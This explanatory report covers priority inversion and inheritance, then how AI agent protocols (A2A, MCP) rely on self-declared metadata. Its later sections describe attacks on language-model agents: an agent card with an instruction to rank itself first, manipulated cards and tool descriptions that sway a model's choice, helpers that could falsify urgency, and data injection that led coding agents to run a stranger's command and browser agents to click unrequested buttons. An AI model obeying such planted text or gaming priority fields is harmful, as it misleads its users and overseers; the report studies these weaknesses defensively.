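The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in their laboratory with a tool that recorded what each task did. They reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, and the recording showed the inversion. The operating system, VxWorks, offered inheritance as an option for its locks, but the option was off for this lock. The engineers could not easily change that lock alone, so they turned inheritance on for every lock of its kind. They tested the change extensively and asked Wind River, the maker of VxWorks, to check for side effects before sending it to Mars, where it fixed the problem.

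The fault appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the middle-priority tasks were very busy. Data rates on Mars were higher than the team had expected or tested for. The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it and was concentrating on the landing software.

Reeves was responding to *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), a widely circulated report of a talk by Wind River's David Wilner. The two accounts agree on the inversion and the remedy but differ on many details.

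| Question | Jones, reporting Wilner's talk | Reeves |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lock protect? | A shared memory area called the information bus | A list inside the message-waiting function |
| What kept the weather task from running? | One long communications task | Several middle-priority tasks |
| What triggered the reset? | A watchdog timer | The task that set up the next cycle |
| Did the resets lose data? | Yes | No data already collected |
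| Why was inheritance off? | Engineers thought a time-critical task could not spare the time | The team overlooked it; Wind River had left it off by default for speed |
| How did engineers make the change? | With a short program, run by a debugging tool that happened to be enabled | With purpose-built update software |

Reeves is the better source on these points because he led the team, and he also explains some of the errors. When Wilner consulted him before the talk, Reeves couldn't find his notes and gave incorrect details from memory. The date of the first resets is less certain. Jones places them a few days into the mission, while *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) gives 27 September.

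### The argument over inheritance

Yodaiken (2004) argues in *Against priority inheritance* that inheritance is a poor choice for most systems with strict deadlines, although Pathfinder made it look like an option that engineers should simply leave on. His company, FSMLabs, made one such system, RTLinux, whose core did not support priority inheritance.

One of his objections is that when a task holds one lock while waiting for another, the high-priority task may have to wait for every critical section in the chain. Adding a task that seems unrelated can lengthen the chain and put a deadline at risk. He also objects that inheritance works only if the system can identify which task's priority to raise. This is hard when a lock lets many tasks read the same data at once, or when any of several tasks might send the message that another is waiting for.

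Yodaiken also found a mistake in the 1990 paper. Under its rule, a task that releases a lock returns to the priority it had when it took that lock. Suppose a low-priority task takes lock A, then lock B, and then inherits a high priority because an urgent task wants A. When it releases B, it returns to low priority although the urgent task is still waiting for A, and middle-priority tasks can interrupt it again. A correct system has to track every lock a task holds and which tasks are waiting for each. This takes more work, and Yodaiken argues that forbidding interruptions is faster for short critical sections. In other cases, he recommends reducing sharing or having one server task manage the resource and handle requests in order of priority.

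Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, took the same side in *priority inheritance* (2005), writing that a system that really needs inheritance is "broken anyway".

Doug Locke's *Priority Inheritance* (LinuxDevices, 2002), a rebuttal to an earlier version of Yodaiken's paper, conceded that the paper's technical arguments were "generally correct" but said they were not new. The real disagreement is over whether programmers can avoid the problem through careful design. Ingo Molnar, who was adapting Linux for strict deadlines, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that Linux has lots of critical sections and "we cannot design around them" (quoted in Huey, 2004). Paul McKenney, another Linux developer, thought priority inheritance worked reasonably well for locks with one holder and was simple to use, though slower than a carefully handmade solution (quoted in Yodaiken, 2006).

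Linux adopted priority inheritance with limits that answer some of the objections to it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Lightweight PI-futexes*, a lock with inheritance can have only one owner, and only that owner can release it. Brandenburg and Bastoni, in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux*, consider inheritance crucial to Linux's performance under strict deadlines, but point out that it fails on machines with several processors if some tasks are restricted to certain processors.

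Tests on phones show another limit of priority inheritance. In *SuperPass*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 16 popular apps on a Google Pixel 8. At the phone's highest refresh rate, the part of an app that prepares each screen image has 8.3 milliseconds per image, but priority inversion delayed it by up to 210 milliseconds. Inheritance shortened the longest waits (the 99.9th percentile) by only 15.6% on average. It also increased the time unrelated low-priority work waited for the processor by 32.6% on the same measure.

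Of the critical sections, 99.9% took no more than 0.171 milliseconds, but the lock holders spent far longer waiting for a processor. Android uses the Completely Fair Scheduler, which does not go by priority alone, so a task with a raised priority may still have to wait. Many locks also had several holders, and inheritance raised the priority of only one. When the researchers instead moved lock holders to the front of the processor's queue, the longest waits fell by 72%. The 2-millisecond wait in the three-task example therefore depends on a scheduler that always runs the highest-priority task first.

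### Delegated work among agents

Priority inversion can also occur among agents without a formal lock. Suppose an orchestrator dealing with an outage asks a shared helper agent to search the company's records. The helper mostly does background work, so its calls to the language model carry a low priority. Calls from ordinary jobs keep going ahead of them, and the orchestrator has to wait for all of those jobs. To prevent this, the system needs to give the helper's calls the priority of the job waiting for them.

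Some systems for serving language models already take the original job into account. When several requests are waiting for the same agent, *Kairos* (2025) orders them by when the user's whole job began, using a start time it records itself. *ProServe* (2025) defines a request's priority as that of the client it originally came from.

*HiveMind* (2026) calls the competition for resources among coding agents "structurally identical" to the problem that operating systems solve, but the timescales are very different. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents hold locks for minutes, whereas databases hold them for milliseconds. In the paper's tests on ten workloads with conflicting tasks, agents using a standard locking method deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another.

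The ceiling protocol prevents deadlock, but it would be hard to apply to agents. It requires a list of who may use each lock, and Lyu and colleagues note that agents often work out their plans as they go. Agents also pause whenever they wait for a tool. Under the n + 1 rule, an agent that pauses 100 times could be delayed by up to 101 critical sections, even if the protocol's other assumptions held.

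Inheritance also gives agents another self-declared field to falsify. An operating system runs the locks itself, so it can track which task is waiting for which. If an agent platform instead relies on a helper to report that an urgent job is waiting, the helper could invent one to get faster service. Lampson and Redell's remedy has a different weakness, because a task gets the higher priority just by taking the lock, even if no urgent task is waiting.

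A helper could also gain without saying anything false. Suppose the low task in the three-task example adds 30 milliseconds of its own work before releasing the lock. This work runs ahead of the middle task, and the high task waits 32 milliseconds instead of 2. Both forms of abuse are inferences from how inheritance works, not experimental findings about agents.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI that helper agents inherit the permissions of the agent that started them. If priority passed down in the same way, a helper started for one urgent search could stay at the front of the queue after the search was over. An agent platform would need its own rule for when delegated priority ends, just as an operating system removes a task's inherited priority when the task releases the lock.

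## Protocol analyses and surveys of what agents declare about themselves

Most of what an A2A client knows about another agent before giving it work comes from that agent's own card. The card includes the agent's name, skills and address, and can also include the organisation that runs it and the kind of login it accepts. A client soon discovers a wrong address because the connection fails, but false skills are harder to detect because the client can't see how the agent works.

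### Searching the A2A specification for gaps

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in version 1.0 of A2A that would remain even if all participants, including the attacker, obeyed every mandatory and recommended rule and used every optional safeguard, such as card signatures. Any weakness found this way comes from the protocol itself, so it affects correct software as well as faulty software.

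The researchers first used language models to turn the specification's prose into a finite-state machine, a map of every condition an interaction can be in and every event that moves it from one to another. For example, a task moves from "working" to "waiting for input" when the agent needs more information. One pass through the text collected definitions, and another collected rules containing words such as "must" and "should". Together they produced 929 statements, of which 283 described a state or a change of state. The models built a separate map from these for each of six stages, from finding an agent to ending a task, and then joined the maps. Removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. People checked the results between stages.

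To test the method, Lotfi and colleagues ran it on 14 other protocols for which correct maps already existed. A language model judged which labels meant the same thing. By that measure, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. The A2A map may therefore lack some transitions, and the search could not find weaknesses that depend on them.

A language model then searched the map for missing checks. Over five runs it proposed 17 different weaknesses, and an automated review kept 16. Three authors examined these by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules prevent them. Excluding the duplicate, the precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

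The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses that the search found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score is possible only if the share is 100%. But the reviewers judged only what the search had proposed, so the score doesn't measure how many weaknesses the search missed. The map seems to help. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a map, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none survived the same review.

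| Stage | Confirmed weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills an agent lists; the rules leave a gap over which signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can leak after a client loses access; parts of a result lack integrity protection; the situation can change between a check and the action that depends on it; nobody verifies the address for notifications |
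| Pausing a task | A request for authorisation can grow too broad; the original requester's identity disappears; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

For three of these weaknesses, Lotfi and colleagues built models that a computer could check exhaustively. They did not test any of the weaknesses on running agents. In each model, an attack was possible with A2A's existing safeguards and impossible once they added their proposed remedy. This supports their reasoning about the rules but does not show how many real systems are exposed, because companies can add their own checks.

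The count also depends on what qualifies as a weakness. Lotfi and colleagues count a matter as a gap in the protocol even if the specification vaguely leaves it to developers. A company that deals only with its contractual partners' agents might disagree, since its contracts cover false claims, but an orchestrator that hires agents from unknown operators has no such protection.

### Card signatures and attestation of skills

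An A2A agent describes each skill in text fields, including an identifier, a name, a description and tags. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the agent writes all of them and the protocol provides no way to verify them. A client might choose an agent for its claimed skill with medical records, send it confidential files and get back invented results. The exchange would raise no protocol error, because the dishonest agent would have followed every rule. If the client passed the results to other agents, the false information would spread.

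Card signatures do not solve this problem. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the card's fields first go into a standard order with standard spacing, so that copies with the same content produce identical text. The publisher signs this text with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed since signing.

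Signing an agent's card helps against impersonation but not exaggeration. If the card offers legal translation into Spanish but the agent's Spanish is poor, the signature is still valid. The signature does make it harder for the publisher to deny the claim later, so a client that received a poor translation can use it as evidence against the key's owner.

An *attestation* is a statement about one party that a different party signs and a receiver can check. Lotfi and colleagues propose attestations for individual skills, each linking a skill to the agent's identity and signing key for a limited period. For instance, a translators' institute could test an agent's Spanish and vouch for it for a year. Clients would have to check the attestation before delegating any task that is sensitive under their own policy.

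Under the proposal, the client must also get the attesters' keys from sources it already trusts and ignore any address for keys on the card. Otherwise a dishonest agent could invent an institute, sign its own attestation and supply the key that confirms it.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation doesn't cover what an agent does at run time. The agent's owner could switch to a cheaper model the day after the Spanish test. The proposal also depends on competent, independent attesters, and the paper does not discuss who they would be or who would pay them.

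### How delegation hides the principal

A2A identifies the caller when two agents connect, not in the messages they exchange, so each agent knows who called it directly but cannot learn from the protocol who made the original request. Suppose Ann asks agent A to arrange a trip. A passes the booking to agent B, which passes the payment to agent C. C knows that B called, but the message has no standard field for naming Ann or A.

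If agent C needs permission to use Ann's account with another service, its request goes back through agents B and A to Ann. To her it looks like a request from A. Neither she nor the service that issues the permission can tell which agent made the request or how many agents are involved. If B is dishonest, it can keep a credential that passes through it and reuse it later.

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that travels with the task and names the original requester and every agent in the chain. They would also make credentials work only for the intended recipient and only when the right sender presents them.

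The missing identity also affects priority. If C limits each customer to ten urgent requests a day, it has to count Ann's request against B, along with requests from B's other customers. C could ask B to name the principal behind each request, but that would be another self-declared field, and B could name Ann on someone else's request and use up her allowance. Across a chain of A2A agents, a scheduler such as ProServe, which ranks requests by their original client, would have to rely on the last agent's claim about who that client was.

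Lotfi and colleagues reported the loss of identity to A2A's maintainers, along with the flaw that lets one client enter another's conversation, which they consider the most severe. They also proposed remedies. To fix the conversation flaw, they want the server to record which client started each conversation and refuse anyone the owner has not admitted. A2A's steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification. The researchers did not include the finding about skills in their report to the maintainers.

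### A survey of published cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 index of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. A valid card had to contain all eight compulsory fields. The count is a poor measure of how widely companies use A2A, because they can also share cards through private registries or enter an agent's details by hand.

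Two people read every card and independently labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, and the other 10 were all split between benign and suspicious. After they discussed those 10, the final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Its description included an instruction to put the agent first, so that it would be recommended ahead of its competitors. The surrounding text looked like ordinary advertising, with an accuracy figure of 94.7% and a claim to support more agent protocols than anyone else in the industry. The paper presents no evidence that the agent stole data or money. Its owner seems to have wanted customers, and so was closer to a self-interested claimant than to an attacker.

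The survey is some evidence that manipulation was rare in public cards in 2026. But it may have been rare only because there was little to gain, just as there is little to gain from faking packet markings that networks erase. There were so few public cards that few orchestrators could have been choosing between agents they didn't know.

### How well language models detect manipulated cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort manipulation of agents' cards into ten kinds. Three aim to influence selection through instructions for the orchestrator, exaggerated claims that improve the card's ranking, or instructions for an automated reviewer. Three misrepresent what the agent does by listing skills that it lacks, skills that don't fit its stated purpose, or skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. The other four are ways of getting a bad card past automated checks.

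Their detector, SecCard, first checks a card's format, then applies fixed rules, for example on suspicious addresses, and asks a language model to judge the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that misleads it cannot make it take any action. The researchers gave nine models the same instructions and tested each on three sets of cards.

The first set was the 310 real cards, of which 28 were suspicious or malicious. For the second, the researchers made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, one for every kind of manipulation, and tested these 600 cards alongside the 60 originals. The last set had 260 manipulated cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no benign ones, so it could not be used to measure false alarms.

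| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Altered cards: false alarms on originals | Synthetic cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
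| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

A high catch rate can be misleading. Phi-4 caught all 28 bad cards in the real set, but it also flagged 131 of the 282 benign ones. An orchestrator that rejected every card Phi-4 flagged would turn away nearly half of the honest agents. GPT-5.5 did much better, catching 25 bad cards and flagging 14 benign ones, but more than a third of the cards it flagged were still harmless.

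False alarms would make up a larger share of flags if bad cards were less common than the 9% in the real set. At 1%, with the same error rates, GPT-5.5 would flag between five and six benign cards for every bad one it caught. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged cards, but less so if the orchestrator works unattended.

The figures for real cards are not directly comparable with the others, because the real set was the only one in which a judge got credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious. This difference partly explains why Mistral Nemo caught 27 of 28 bad cards in one test and about a quarter in another. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also missed 60% of the altered cards that it only had to call suspicious.

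The false alarm rate on the 60 original cards is also surprisingly low for some judges. The researchers chose these cards at random from the benign ones in the real set, yet Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5% of them, compared with 25.9% of all 282. The paper does not explain the difference. The larger set is probably the better guide to how many honest agents a judge would reject.

Most judges detected exaggeration less reliably than direct instructions. On the altered cards, Claude Opus 4.8 caught every instruction aimed at the orchestrator but only 75% of the attempts to improve a ranking, and GPT-5.4-mini caught 98% and 52% respectively. GPT-5.5 caught all of both kinds on the altered cards but missed 14% of the ranking attempts on the synthetic cards. This is a problem for an orchestrator because exaggeration is the manipulation that honest but ambitious sellers are most likely to try.

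The judges also differed in speed, averaging from 1.1 to 16.9 seconds per synthetic card, although the slower models ran on the researchers' own modest hardware.

The people who labelled the real cards saw only their text, so a benign label means that nothing in the card looked wrong, not that the agent does what the card promises. A short, modest card for a translation service might belong to an agent that sends every document to a competitor, while an agent whose card claims 94.7% accuracy might achieve it.

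The altered and synthetic cards have a related limitation. The researchers decided which ones were deceptive when they made them, so the tests mostly measure whether a judge can spot deception that shows in the wording. If an agent falsely lists a plausible skill in plain language, its card could be identical to an honest competitor's, and no judge could tell them apart by reading.

The tests also stop before an orchestrator chooses an agent, so they do not measure how often a manipulated card would succeed. However, other experiments have found that descriptions can sway a model's choice of tool. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues suggest monitoring agents after they start work to check whether their behaviour matches their cards.

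### Tool labels and names in MCP

MCP's documentation is more explicit that a declaration proves little. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contains the rule on untrusted labels described in the first section. A stricter note in the official TypeScript software kit (Model Context Protocol, *ToolAnnotationsSchema*) says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server, and that even a tool's title may not describe it accurately.

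The default values of the labels give servers a reason to lie. According to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 explanation, clients should assume that a tool without labels can change or destroy data, is unsafe to run twice and deals with outside systems. This rule is cautious, but it means that adding a label can only make a tool look safer. A server may avoid a confirmation prompt by falsely marking its tool as read-only, while an honest server that omits the labels gets the same prompts as the riskiest tool. Many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

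A label describes only one tool, so even a true label can miss a danger that comes from combining tools. A tool that searches a user's email is much riskier if the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send data to strangers. The dangerous combinations of skills that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe raise the same problem in A2A. MCP's maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing instead of labels.

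The current revision, from July 2026, takes a similar approach to names. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports its own name and version, and the protocol does not verify them. They are for display, logging and debugging, and the *Overview* says software should not change its behaviour because of them or rely on them for security. The specification treats "should not" as weaker than "must not", so a server that gave faster service to clients with a certain name would be ignoring strong advice but not breaking an absolute rule. Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, the documentation of the Python kit, says never to use the server's name for behaviour or security.

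A server can treat customers differently based on the credentials they present, for which MCP has a separate authorisation framework. The July revision forbids servers from inferring a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection, since one connection may carry unrelated tasks. A server that keeps a record of clients that abuse urgent requests therefore has to attach the record to a credential.

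MCP lets one declaration, the client's list of capabilities, affect behaviour directly. A server must not rely on any capability that the client leaves out of its request. Falsely claiming a capability does little harm to others. If a client declares that it can show the user a form but can't, the server may ask it to show one, and the client's own request will probably fail.

### Crawlers that do not give their names

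For decades, browsers and crawlers have usually sent their names in the User-Agent header. The header contains no proof of identity, so any program can send the name of a popular browser. Website owners still use it to decide which crawlers to admit. Many also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that all crawlers, or specific named ones, should not visit.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its crawlers' identity. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched pages while identifying itself as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about them.

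Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside cloud browser service, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is acting for that user, not crawling. A reliable identity check could help settle the first point, which is factual. The second is about what the rules for crawlers should cover, and the two companies could disagree about that even if every request carried perfect proof of identity.

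The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth working group in 2025 to develop such a check. Under the design it took up, the operator of a crawler or agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. A website can then confirm that the request came from that operator, which it cannot do from the User-Agent header.

As with agent cards, the signature does not prove anything else the sender claims. An operator could sign a request and still misstate whether it wants the page to answer one user's question or to train a model. A signature scheme also does not identify crawlers that do not sign. A website could refuse all unsigned requests, but it would then turn away ordinary visitors, whose browsers do not sign theirs.

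### Credits for AI agents in Git

Programmers often use Git to record changes to their code. Each change, called a commit, names an author and a committer. The commit message can also end with lines called trailers, which credit co-authors, and AI coding tools often add a trailer with their own name. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git authenticates none of these fields, so contributors can add any name they like or remove one.

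Segal and colleagues wanted to know how often AI agents help fix security flaws. They started with 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. They then searched the history of 7,643 code repositories for signs of AI agents and matched the results to the commits that the advisories cited, which gave 498 advisories.

Two of the researchers checked the matched advisories by hand and discarded 29, because the commits behind them credited one of two people whose first name was Devin, which is also the name of an AI coding agent. One of the two people accounted for 28 of the 29. The credits were accurate, but the software had wrongly matched them to the agent. An operator that used such names to give agents a lower priority would have penalised two human programmers.

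Of the 469 remaining advisories, 448 cited commits that credited an agent directly. In the other 21, the cited commit had only added instructions or settings for an agent. Segal and colleagues call the first group "direct attribution" rather than verified authorship because a commit trailer does not show whether the agent took part or how much of the code it wrote.

Credits can also go missing, since trailers may disappear when a project combines several commits into one, and some tools add them more consistently than others. Claude appeared in 68% of the advisories with a direct credit, but Segal and colleagues warn against reading this as its market share. The share of advisories linked to agents rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. Greater use of agents probably explains much of the increase, but a change in how often people and tools declare that use would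 also affect the figure.

The study found no forged trailers, though it was not designed to look for them. Contributors may have more reason to leave out a true credit than to invent one, particularly if a project restricts work done by AI.

Segal and colleagues recommend replacing free-form trailers with a structured record of whether an agent wrote, reviewed, tested or documented a change, and the name of the person who accepted it. Fixed categories would prevent the confusion over people called Devin. But contributors would still have to fill in most of the record themselves, because GitHub can identify the account that submitted a change but not the tool that wrote it on the contributor's computer.

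## Experiments on how language models treat metadata they cannot check

In many agent systems, a language model decides how to interpret a tool's description, an email's sender or the name on a chat message. It reads them all as text and usually cannot check them. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how easily this text can mislead a model.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

When several tools can do the same job, a model chooses between them based on what their developers wrote about them. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how far a developer could influence this choice by editing only the description. They took requests from a public benchmark, each needing one tool, and added a second tool that worked identically. They then edited the second tool's description and counted how often the model used each tool correctly.

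A tool's place in the list also affects how often a model uses it. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran all 258 requests twice, once with each tool first.

Later papers cite this study as finding that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold. That figure comes from a description that combined several kinds of promotion, such as claims of effectiveness and popularity. GPT-4.1 correctly used the promoted tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of 12.2 to 1. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was 11.2 to 1.

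The same combined description was less effective in a larger test with ten models. On average, they used the promoted tool in 56.3% of cases and the original in 18.3%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. With a simpler description that only asserted the tool's superiority, the figures were 81.8% and 7.3%, or about 11 to 1. The two descriptions differed most in their effect on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It used the promoted tool only slightly more often than the original when given the combined description, but never used the original when given the simpler one. Tenfold effects therefore occur beyond the two models tested earlier, but the wording that produces them varies.

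Some edits were not deceptive. For example, adding usage examples to a tool's description, as MCP's documentation recommends, raised the ratio to 1.13 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Users in these tests lost nothing, because both tools did the same thing. GPT-4.1 completed about 81% of requests correctly with or without the promotion. The promotion would instead harm the developer of the other tool. The study does not show whether a model would still choose a promoted tool that worked badly.

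### Favouritism among real tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour some real tools over others when the tools' descriptions are left unedited. They collected ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The tools in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. Seven models each handled 100 requests per group. Each model saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

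The researchers measured favouritism as half the sum of the absolute differences between each tool's share of the calls and an equal share. If a model always chooses the same tool out of five, that tool's share is 0.8 above an equal share and the other four are each 0.2 below, so the score is (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.8, the highest possible. They also did this calculation for positions in the list. A model that always chose the first tool, whichever it was, would score 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions.

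| Model | Favouritism between tools | Favouritism between places in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A score of 0.33 between tools means that a third of the calls would have to move to other tools for each tool to get an equal share. Models relied more on list order when no tool in the group stood out. An operator can cancel the effect of order by shuffling the list, but the models will still choose some tools more often than others. Five of the seven models tended to choose the same tools, so a developer whose tool one model does not choose may not do much better with another.

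The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but the features that Blankenstein and colleagues examined explained less than 40% of the variation between tools. Promotional wording had little consistent effect, which seems to contradict the tenfold figure. But Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording, whereas Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 tools that differed in many ways. Perhaps few of those tools' descriptions made the bold assertions that worked best for Faghih and colleagues.

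Blankenstein and colleagues found that editing tool descriptions changed tool choices. Replacing the description of each group's most popular tool with random text shifted about 42% of Gemini's choices, on average. Swapping it with the least popular tool's description shifted about 34%. The effect varied widely between groups, and changing only the tools' names usually had less effect.

Training may also lead a model to favour a tool. After a small Qwen3 model received extra training on text full of one tool's metadata, that tool's share of calls among the tools in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Most of the rise came in the first third of the extra training.

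One proposed remedy is to have a small model list the tools that can do the job and then pick one at random. In tests, 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable, and it found 89% of the suitable ones. This spread calls more evenly among the tools in most of the groups shown. It also removes the advantage of a boastful description, but the small model still relies on descriptions to decide which tools are suitable, so a tool that falsely claimed the right skill could get the same share of calls as an honest one. A tool that was better than its rivals would get no extra calls for being better.

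### Names, descriptions and inputs

An MCP tool also has a *parameter schema*, which specifies the inputs it accepts and how to arrange them. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that these schemas vary a lot, even between tools with the same name. In metadata from 367,174 tools, 169 records named `send_email` used 78 different sets of inputs.

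The researchers changed one part of the metadata at a time to test how much each part affects which tool a model chooses. They used five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, with 50 requests for each. Five models from 2026 chose among two, three or five tools. Every tool could do the job, and none of the metadata was false.

They gave each tool every place in the list equally often and used a statistical model to separate the effect of place from that of metadata. In this model, the chance of choosing tool i is

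P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common or more complete version of the metadata and 0 if it has the other version. β is the effect of having that version, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position. If the position effect were the same for two tools, the one with that version would be exp(β) times as likely to be chosen as the one without it. The table shows the results for choices among three tools.

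| What the researchers changed | Estimates clearly different from zero |
|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 |
| Description | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 |

Among the clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names, which correspond to differences of about 46 times and 4.4 times. Models usually favoured tools that listed each input separately over tools that grouped them, and they favoured descriptions that explained the inputs. When only the tool names differed, a tool's position often determined the choice. In one task, four of the five models chose the first of three tools in 79% to 96% of trials.

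Schemas seem to matter because models use them to judge whether a tool suits the request. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's recipient field so that it seemed to require an ID number, the models chose that tool over one with the usual field name in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the new name was a harmless synonym, they chose it in 35% to 51%. When the request included copying in another person and only one tool could do so, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second, so a real requirement can outweigh list order. But when that tool also had the misleading field name, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

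Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the text about parameters had the least effect of all their changes. But they scrambled the explanations of the inputs, whereas Li and colleagues changed the names and arrangement of the inputs themselves. Li and colleagues' schema results also don't show that schemas matter more than boasting, because their longer descriptions only explained how the tools worked.

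A schema is somewhat harder to fake than a claim to be the best tool, because a call will probably fail if the server cannot handle the inputs it advertises. But a developer can still put a clear, convenient schema on a poor service, so the schema is not evidence of the quality of the results.

### When a model misreads a sound field

In the studies of tool selection, developers wrote the descriptions of their own tools, which they were entitled to do. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines fields that an outsider has no right to fill in. For instance, the sender's address and the message's ID number in an email are trusted data because the email service sets them. The subject and body are untrusted because the sender can write anything there.

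Ordinary software keeps a message's trusted fields separate from its body, but an agent passes them all to the model as text. The model may then mistake part of the body for part of a trusted field. If a user asks who sent a message, the model may name the wrong person even though the email service recorded the right one. An outsider can in effect use the message body to set a field that the platform reserved for itself. A help desk's own priority rating on a ticket might be misread in the same way, though the study did not test priority fields.

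Choi and colleagues call this *agent data injection*. The model keeps working on the user's task but relies on false information. For example, an agent told to apply only fixes suggested by a project's maintainer may follow that instruction but be wrong about who the maintainer is. In the better-known *instruction injection*, the model treats an outsider's text as a command and abandons the user's task for the attacker's.

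The researchers wrote 157 test cases using calendars, shared files, emails, software discussions, paper reviews and web pages. Of these, 112 were in JSON, a text format programs use to exchange records, and 45 were summaries of web pages. The researchers asked six models simple questions about the cases, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

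| Model | Attacks that succeeded on JSON | Attacks that succeeded on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |

Without an attack, the models read both formats well, answering 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly. The percentages for the web attacks are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model, and small differences between models mean little.

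Choi and colleagues also tested finished products. Three browser agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) clicked buttons their users had not asked them to click. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because they attributed it to a maintainer. In another test, the same three coding agents accepted a code change without reading the real code.

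Asking the user for approval did not solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but did not say what it would click on. The coding agents explained their actions with the false facts that had misled them, so a user who trusted the explanation would probably approve.

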